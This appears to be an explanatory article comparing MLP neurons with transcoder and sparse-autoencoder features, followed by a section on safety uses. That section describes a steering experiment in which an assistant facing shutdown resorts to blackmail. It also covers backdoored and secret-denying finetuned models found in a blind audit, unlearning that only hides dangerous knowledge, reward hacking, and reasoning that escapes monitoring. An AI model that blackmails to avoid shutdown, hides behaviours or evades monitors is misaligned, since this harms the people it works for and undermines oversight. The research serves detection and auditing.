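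In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for all the other features together. In the later layers, keeping only the strongest neurons, as many as the transcoder had active features, did at least as well as the transcoder.

This test favors neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. The test also covers only tiny changes, as an ordinary gradient does. Still, a feature that correctly combined several neurons should have improved the match, and the other features hardly improved it.

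If a feature reflects something real in the model, a transcoder trained from a different random start should find it again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer and counted the features whose encoder and decoder both had a match above 0.7 in the other transcoder. They used TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features active on each token, here 64.

| Features in the transcoder | Features that recur | Share of these that are neuron features |
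|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |

Only about 2% of the features in the largest transcoder recur across training runs, and their number is close to the layer's 20,480 poles. Any one of the other 98% would probably not appear in another run.

The result is quite different for JumpReLU transcoders, which give each feature its own threshold for firing. In a dictionary of about 262,000 features, 67,000 recurred, and only 13,000 of the full 262,000 were neuron features. So at least 54,000 of the recurring features were not copies of neurons. This is probably the best evidence in the study that transcoders find something extra, and it matters in practice because the published Gemma transcoders are also JumpReLU models. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they can't yet say what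 these features are.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked how far features move during training. In a TopK transcoder, the encoders of neuron features ended up at right angles to their random starting directions, while those of other features kept a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with theirs. At that similarity, a vector has turned by about 61 degrees, and only 23% of its squared length still lies along its starting direction, so the paper's description of the other features as barely moving is too strong for the typical one. In the JumpReLU transcoder they checked, most features that ever fired had turned a long way, whether or not they matched a neuron.

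The starting point influences the result. When the team started the encoders at neuron directions instead of random ones, the share that ended up with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. Training therefore does little to determine many of the encoder directions. This makes it risky to treat any one direction as a discovery about the model. It also weakens the definition of a neuron feature, because a feature that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with an unrelated random start can't have a similarity above 0.6 with any neuron, even if it fires on exactly the same tokens.

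Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values, or with every decoder vector kept at a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting value. These SAEs scored about as well as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and making targeted edits to a model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

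The same team also made artificial data from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. Three of four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in this data but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE can therefore account for most of the variation in its data and still miss most of the rare features it is supposed to find.

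### Replacing the MLP layers

Researchers also want a simplified model that behaves like the original, so that an explanation of the simplified model also applies to the original. They can judge such a replacement by reconstruction error, which measures how far each layer's output is from the original's, or by KL divergence, which measures how far the final predictions are from the original's.

A replacement for a layer can have a lower squared error than another and still change the model's prediction more. Suppose the layer outputs (10, 1) and only the second number affects the next-token prediction. A replacement that outputs (6, 1) has a squared error of 16 but leaves the prediction unchanged, while one that outputs (10, 0) has a squared error of 1 but changes the prediction.

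Shabalin and Piotrowski built a replacement from the neurons by keeping only the 32 to 128 strongest activations in each layer. In Gemma 3 4B, this alone gave a worse reconstruction than always using the layer's average output. After they multiplied each layer's pruned output by a trained matrix, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders across the models tested, but their reconstruction error remained substantially higher. Further corrections reduced the reconstruction error without improving the predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but does not affect the model's behaviour.

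The correction doesn't make the neurons harder to interpret. It is linear, so each neuron still adds a multiple of one fixed vector, though not the original vector. The correction matrix is also small, with about 6.6 million entries per layer in Gemma 3 4B, compared with about 1.3 billion weights in a transcoder with 262,000 features.

But the comparison favored the neurons, because the team trained the correction partly to lower the KL divergence and used the published transcoders as they were. A fairer test would give the transcoders the same extra training. The published Gemma transcoders beat the pruned neurons at practical sizes on a measure of how completely a circuit diagram accounts for a model's answer, but TopK transcoders didn't.

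### Detecting a property with one unit

If a dictionary separates a model's concepts, its features should be good for detecting them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline was on the front page. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on SAE features and on the residual stream. They then tested whether adding SAE probes would help a researcher who already had five ordinary kinds of probe.

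With plenty of data, the researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. SAE probes gave no overall advantage when examples were scarce or unbalanced, or when some labels were wrong. They often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One SAE feature scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English, but only 0.64 when the team translated the texts into French. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

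Some early successes also disappeared once the team improved the ordinary probes. One SAE feature revealed that many sentences labelled grammatical in a standard dataset were not, but an ordinary probe found such errors too. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even the model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage, so they don't see their study as a verdict on SAEs in general.

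Their ordinary probes used the residual stream, so their results are not evidence about neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the same tasks with neurons and transcoder features, limiting each probe to one unit. Neurons did better on average in all eight models. In Gemma 3 4B, neurons did better on 70 tasks, transcoder features did better on 18, and the two tied on 25.

### Word pairs and the colour red

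The tasks on which transcoders did better were consistently about word pairs like "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore collected 1,500 common pairs from web text and trained probes to distinguish texts containing a pair from texts containing only one of its words. Probes that used eight neurons from one of the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B had average scores of 0.98 to 0.99.

But a unit can help to detect a pair without representing it. The team took the best single unit for each pair and checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the pair at all:

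| Units | Strongest example contains the pair |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, published transcoder | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, ordinary TopK transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, Matryoshka transcoder | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons in routed experts | 20.1% |

The Gemma transcoder clearly did better here, which fits the finding in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that early layers spread word pairs over several neurons. The Qwen results show that much depends on the transcoder's training. Matryoshka training, which makes the first part of the dictionary work without the rest, raised the figure from 2.6% to 21.7%, although both transcoders scored about equally well as probes. The result also casts doubt on the neurons' success in the other 113 tasks, since some of those neurons may only be correlated with the property they detect.

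The last row comes from a mixture-of-experts model. Its neurons did far better than the dense models' neurons, presumably because it has many more neurons, although the router's sorting of tokens may also have helped.

The transcoder's advantage doesn't prove that the model represents "social security" as a single unit. Later layers might read the several neurons separately, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents the pairs that the transcoder finds.

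The case of the Russian word for "red" shows how a transcoder feature can be more specific than any neuron. Of the three neurons in layer 22 that fire on the word, number 5039 also fires on "transparent", number 7405 fires on colours in general, and number 10102 fires on words that sound alike, such as "red" and "teddy". One transcoder feature that responds only to "red" has a decoder close to this mixture of output vectors:

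0.68 × neuron 5039 + 0.38 × neuron 7405 + 0.15 × neuron 10100 + 0.09 × neuron 4137

The last two neurons respond to similar-sounding fragments such as "rid" and to the letter R. The mixture has a similarity of 0.85 with the feature's decoder, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The mixture also makes intuitive sense because the neurons have "red" in common, whereas "transparent" isn't a colour and "teddy" shares only a sound with "red".

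However, this feature came from one of the team's own TopK transcoders. The published Gemma transcoder, which did well on word pairs, failed to separate the meanings here. Its circuit for this prompt contained only copies of the three neurons, including one that mixed "red" with "transparent" as neuron 5039 does.

### Automated scores and random networks

Studies that compare neurons with learned features have usually given the features higher automated scores. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, by Mengyu Ye and colleagues, reports that the gap is small when neurons get the same treatment. They used *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, and treated the neurons as if they were an SAE's features. In one version they kept only the ten largest activations on each token. These are some of the results for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

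| Units | Predicting activity from a description | Detecting concepts | Separating linked concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Transcoder features | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| All neurons | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Keeping only the ten strongest neurons nearly closes the gap in the first column, but these ten account for only 16% of the variation in the layer's output, compared with 70% for the SAE. The dictionaries were also better at separating concepts that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession, though Ye's team found the score for this very unstable.

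The last row is the most worrying because it suggests that an untrained layer can score nearly as well as a trained one on the first two tests. A high score on those tests is therefore weak evidence about either neurons or dictionaries.

In Ye and colleagues' study, one author also read the ten strongest examples for 50 units of each kind, without knowing the kind of each unit. This reader found a pattern in 14 of the neurons, 18 of the neurons when only the ten strongest neurons counted, 15 of the SAE features and 27 of the transcoder features. The transcoder's lead came mostly from features for surface patterns such as a particular word. The result counts against both neurons and SAE features, since most of each had no clear pattern. These rates are also far below Cammarata's 90%, but this study used one reader and an older, smaller model, and considered only positive activations.

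Ye's team compared decoder vectors with neurons' output vectors and found that 66% of the transcoder's features had a similarity below 0.3 with every neuron. This is consistent with Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that most features aren't copies of neurons but that the copies fire much more often. To explain the unmatched features, Ye's team suggests that the transcoder may have split the neurons into simpler parts or learned features that the layer doesn't contain.

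Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, show that a dictionary can produce readable features even when the model has learned nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature and then used the description to judge which marked tokens had activated it. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When the researchers instead gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

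The likely reason is that a random network still preserves information about which token it received, so an SAE can find a readable feature for a single word. This would also explain a difference that Heap and colleagues found but the scores did not capture. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, while features in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens. So the SAEs picked up something the models had learned. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same difference in their one-layer model.

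### What defenders of dictionaries can reply

Some of the negative results for SAEs don't apply to transcoders. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* that transcoder features were significantly easier to interpret than SAE features from the same model. *Sparse Transformer* reports that, in the small model trained on children's stories, a transcoder's vectors were on average 53% more similar to the model's true output vectors than an SAE's were.

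Newer designs may also do better. On *SAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs separated concepts much better than other designs, despite slightly worse reconstruction. But when Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs as probes, the newer ones did at most slightly better, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Another reply is that training can miss things that exist. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new MLP layer to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B, with the same design and number of neurons. Only 73% of the original neurons had a close match in the copy. If a network with the ideal design fails to recover 27% of the neurons, a transcoder's failure to find a feature twice is weak evidence that the feature isn't real. But anyone who wants to rely on a particular feature still needs a way to tell whether it is real.

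Shabalin and Piotrowski's evidence has gaps that could favour either side. It comes only from base models and mostly from English text, and it covers only strong neuron activations. They also can't fully explain why some transcoders have many more neuron features than others.

As a compromise between the two approaches, they trained a transcoder in which every feature belongs to one neuron and can fire only when that neuron is among the strongest in its layer. Each neuron has 16 of these features, which can divide its activations into narrower uses. The unexplained share of the layer's output rose only from 19.5% to 22.1%, and the KL divergence fell slightly. A researcher could then start with the neuron and use the learned features only where the neuron mixes several things, as neuron 5039 does with "red" and "transparent". However, a judge model could not tell the resulting groups of texts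 apart any better than those from an ordinary transcoder or from k-means.

For mixture-of-experts models, even this may not be worthwhile. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, or 263,168 poles, about as many as a typical transcoder has features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder on such a layer, its features matched only 26% of the neurons. They recommend using a transcoder only if it has at least four times as many features as the layer has neurons, which in practice rules out transcoders for models of this kind.

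## What interpretable neurons are good for in safety work

Mechanistic interpretability grew partly out of concern about AI safety, so it matters whether readable neurons help people notice and prevent bad behaviour. People usually monitor a model by reading what it writes, including its reasoning, but this may be getting less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that inspect activations directly could catch reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

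In the second part of their November 2026 study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons can serve as such tools in open-weight models.

### Detecting harmful text without labelled examples

Most detectors that use a model's activations are probes, which need labelled examples of what they should detect. These may not exist for a new kind of harm. Shone and Dunlap's method needs no labels. A Claude agent, or a simple similarity search, chooses neurons that seem to match a category of harmful text, based on the passages that activate them most, their machine-written descriptions and the tokens that the J-lens links to their output vectors. The activations of the chosen neurons then indicate whether a new text belongs to the category.

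These detectors generally did better than keyword search and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Keyword search is easy to beat because a search for "bomb" flags histories of the Second World War and misses a threat that avoids the word. Similarity search is a more informative comparison because it can also match texts by meaning.

The neurons need no extra training, but someone has to describe them first, and each new model needs its own descriptions. A researcher can then set up detectors for many categories without labelling any examples.

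Developers who have labels will probably still prefer a trained probe. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when an AI agent is reward hacking, or cheating to get a good score instead of doing its task. Three of its authors also worked on the neuron paper by Tigges and colleagues.

A neuron can also be useful for detection without being readable. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identified "safety neurons" by contrasting activations, not by reading the neurons. A detector built from these neurons could predict whether a response would be harmful before the model began to write it. The safety neurons made up about 5% of the neurons in the models tested, which would be about 23,000 in a model like Llama 3.1 8B. So a good neuron-based detector is evidence that neurons are readable only if someone chose its neurons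 by reading them, as Shone and Dunlap did.

### Steering without training a vector

Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons' output vectors steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. The steering result is better than the detection result because the neurons match the trained methods and still need no labels.

How useful it is for neurons to match a trained method depends on how well that method works, and for some safety problems trained methods work badly. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering could switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger, in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction taken from a probe did no better than random directions, and no single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking at least one of them.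 A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user who suspects a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger. Neurons may do better than these directions.

Steering can also have side effects that aren't apparent from a neuron's label. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* found that many of the neurons most important for safety are also important for helpfulness, but activate in different patterns for each. Pushing the shared neurons towards the helpfulness pattern made the models less safe, and pushing them the other way made the models less helpful. Harabor and colleagues add that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

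### A blind audit of 68 models

Finetuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, can give a model behaviours that its outputs rarely show. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in the base model. They studied cases including backdoors, emergent misalignment (where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general) and subliminal learning (where a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs). They conclude that finetuning reuses neurons in the roles they acquired during the original training. If so, descriptions written for the base model remain useful after finetuning.

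凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes a blind audit that tested this on 68 LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Fifty-eight contained a hidden behaviour and ten were clean. Some adapters planted false facts. Others, called Taboo models, hinted at a secret word but never said it, and denied it when someone guessed correctly.

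Claude Opus 5.5 audited the 58 altered models without knowing what each had been trained to do. It audited each model three times with each of three sets of tools, for 174 audits per set.

| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the directions that finetuning changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, and neuron readings | 75% |

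The neuron readings account for 14 of the 35 percentage points of improvement, because the second auditor gained the other 21 without them. That is still a useful gain, especially for behaviours that never appear in the output. One model would talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, so the model never showed this behaviour, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times.

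The percentages cover only the altered models, so they don't include false alarms. Ten clean models are too few to measure the false alarm rate well. An auditor that correctly cleared all ten might still wrongly flag as many as a quarter of clean models in general.

Comparing a model with its base model is useful for someone who has downloaded an altered version of a public model, but less useful when the problem arose during the original training. Developers could compare checkpoints saved during training, but they would have to work out which checkpoint came before the problem, and much else changes between checkpoints.

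### Hidden knowledge after unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to make a model forget a dangerous subject. Developers usually check it with a multiple-choice test, on which a model that has forgotten the subject should do no better than guessing. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models trained to unlearn cybersecurity and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

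According to 凤凰网, the test has 1,987 questions. When the models had to choose a letter from A to D, some scored close to 25%, the rate for guessing. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the answers themselves. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

"Most" is a fairly low bar. If a model kept a third of its knowledge and guessed among four answers on the rest, the right answer would come first on half the questions (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2). A model could have lost more than half of its knowledge and still be among the 14. The result still shows that a score near 25% is poor evidence that a model has lost all of its knowledge.

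This finding required only a different way of scoring, but neurons helped explain how the models hid the answers. In some models, cybersecurity text seems to disrupt the computation, much like a backdoor triggered by the subject. In others, the answer forms in earlier layers and the model suppresses it near the output. In a few models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some correct answers rank first again. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test produced the backdoor-like disruption.

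Other work supports the conclusion without using neurons. 凤凰网 cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger, who retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. Accuracy on other facts, which the models couldn't have inferred from the first set, returned to 88% of its original level. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that researchers at Microsoft and UMass recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests.

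Knowing which neurons hold a fact doesn't make the fact easy to delete. For 15 of the 18 facts in the first part of their study, the researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove each fact, according to 凤凰网. Many of those neurons are presumably used for other things too. Disabling the John neuron to remove knowledge of a password cracker would also affect answers to questions about the Gospels.

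### Ordinary text and unfamiliar situations

The objection from testingthewaters, that neurons may be harder to read in unfamiliar situations, matters most for safety, because models can behave in ways their creators didn't expect, sometimes years after training. On this view, a theory of neurons should be judged by its predictions about new situations as well as its success on ordinary documents, which is easier to achieve. The meaning of BERT's unit 221 changes from one dataset to the next, which is a reason to take the objection seriously.

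In one test that testingthewaters proposes, researchers would show a model a list of recent observations from a randomly generated decision problem and ask it to predict the next one. The model can't have memorised the answer, so it has to learn a new pattern from the prompt, and its neurons might play roles that no description based on web pages mentions. Another test would use text that developers emphasise in training, such as system prompts and the constitutions that set out how a model should behave. Neurons that respond to such text are clearly relevant to safety, but a sample of web text would contain few examples of it.

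testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the results hold for their models, whose designs aren't public.

Tigges and colleagues found that agents can write text that activates a neuron very strongly, so researchers don't have to wait for an unusual input to turn up. The audit also found behaviours that its prompts never triggered, but these were about familiar things such as food. A new strategy for deceiving people might use familiar neurons in an unfamiliar combination, which descriptions of single neurons wouldn't reveal.

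### From a named concept to a model's aims

Even an accurate name for a neuron can leave out what matters for safety. If a deception neuron fires while an agent is writing a report, the agent may be deceiving its user or describing a fraud it found in the accounts.

Researchers at Anthropic ran into this problem with learned features. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) compared several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In their test, an AI assistant learns that someone is about to shut it down and has a chance to blackmail that person. Two of the features had similar top examples and promoted similar tokens, but only one made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened. Their connections to later features suggest that this one concerns acting out of desperation, while the other concerns only describing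 a willingness to act.

They then made ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the one that changed the answer. A score of 0 means that it always put the correct feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5. With only the top examples, the score was 0.457. Adding the tokens that each feature directly promotes improved the score only to 0.446, while adding the feature's later connections instead improved it to 0.381.

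The groups were deliberately hard, and the experiment used learned features rather than neurons. Still, Shone and Dunlap choose neurons from similar information, although the J-lens partly accounts for later layers. The experiment suggests they would choose better if they also looked at which later neurons each neuron affects. Tigges and colleagues already do this when they trace subcircuits.

Better neuron labels wouldn't be enough to determine what a model is trying to do, because an aim is a pattern of choices across many situations. An inactive deception neuron also wouldn't prove that a model is honest, since the model might deceive people through neurons that nobody has labelled.

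### Are readable neurons enough for oversight?

Overseers would have to follow whole replies rather than single tokens. inneratom-ai estimates that a 500-token reply from Gemma 3 27B would involve about 143 million activations. Nobody has yet explained a long piece of agentic work neuron by neuron. Most of the circuits researchers have traced concern short answers, such as a state capital or the sum of two numbers.

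AI agents, which can read far more than people can, did the reading in the audit, so some of the difficulty shifts to them. Claude Opus 5.5 both conducted the audits and judged them. It could judge them because the researchers already knew what each model was hiding, which someone auditing a new model would not know.

Safety researchers can also use newer tools instead of neurons. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a residual stream activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its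 output.

The descriptions also helped explain why an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They suggested that the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with untranslated replies. No published neuron study has traced a model's odd behaviour to its cause in the training data in this way.

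But these descriptions can be false. For a text about a dynasty, they may mention a king who doesn't appear in it, though they usually get the theme right. A neuron's label can also be wrong, but anyone can check the neuron's activation and output vector in the model itself. An auditor could use the descriptions to form a hypothesis and then use neurons to test it.

Defenders can also reply that a tool doesn't have to explain a whole model to make it safer. Two leading interpretability teams have moved towards this view. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems. Lindsey reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. By this standard, a detector that needs little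 compute and catches some harmful text is useful, but it would be a mistake to treat a model as safe because the detector flagged nothing.

### Demonstrations that would change minds

Sceptics would have good reason to reconsider if neurons helped to predict a failure before anyone had seen it. One team could train a model normally until it developed an unwanted behaviour that nobody had planted. A second team, without an earlier copy of the model, would use neurons to predict what the model would do in unusual situations. The second team's predictions would have to be better than those of people who had read only the prompts, the comparison testingthewaters suggests.

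A real incident would also be a good test. Lindsey writes that investigations of misbehaving agents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. If researchers could identify the neurons behind an agent's decision to break a rule, and correctly predict which changes to those neurons or to the prompt would have prevented it, they would have explained a much more complex behavior than naming a capital city.

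As a control in the audit, researchers could give another auditor the same neuron readings with the descriptions shuffled among the neurons. The most worrying result for defenders would be if it also reached 75%, because the gain then wouldn't come from understanding what the neurons do. Researchers could also add auditors that use learned features or natural language autoencoders, and give every auditor the same time and computing budget. If the auditors using neurons did much worse than these, especially on jailbreaks and other unfamiliar text, needing less compute would be a poor reason to rely on neurons.
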